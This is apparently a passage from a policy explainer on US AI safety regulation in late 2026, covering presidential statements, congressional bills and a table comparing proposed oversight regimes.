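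Trump's public position on AI risk changed during the autumn, but he still opposed binding rules. On September 14, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed the pledge, whose first layer covers biological and chemical threats. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

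These remarks are consistent with keeping the voluntary review and adding more pledges. They give little support to a law that would let auditors fine-tune a developer's safety plan or let Commerce stop its work, although Trump hasn't commented publicly on every bill. He could veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. But his administration has already used compulsory power against Anthropic, so it could still intervene in a particular case while opposing regulation in general.

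House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said in September that technology had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". But Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a safety bill with fellow Republican Ted Cruz of Texas and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said it was the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027.

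Democrats did well in the November midterm elections, which may affect oversight more than legislation. Before the vote, House Democrats had begun planning a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, that they would create if they won the chamber, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Such a committee could demand the framework's text and the list of reviewed models without waiting for a court to decide the Protect Democracy lawsuit, though the administration could resist.

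### The framework and its alternatives compared

The entries for the framework below combine the published order with what unnamed sources said about the text. The FRONTIER Act is listed in place of the draft Great American AI Act, which its sponsors developed into the FRONTIER Act.

| | Framework | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
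| Who must act | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Developers, in three size groups | Companies earning $500 million or more from a covered system | Developers and their evaluators | Six companies, by promise only |
| Models | Strong hacking ability (order); closed models only (unnamed sources) | More than 10^26 training operations | More than $100 million of computing power | Frontier models | Frontier models |
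| Who tests | Government officials | Private auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | No testing before release | Registered private evaluators | Company staff and outside auditors |
| Power to block release | None | Commerce order, with court review later | None; shutdown orders only after an incident | Court order that Commerce must request | None |
| Reporting | The order requires no public results | Public safety plans and redacted assessments; confidential incident reports | Confidential incident reports | Evaluators tell Commerce about imminent risks | Auditors report to a board committee |
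| Status, December 2026 | Complete but unpublished | In House committees | Introduced, not law | Not introduced; revision promised | Signed, not legally binding |
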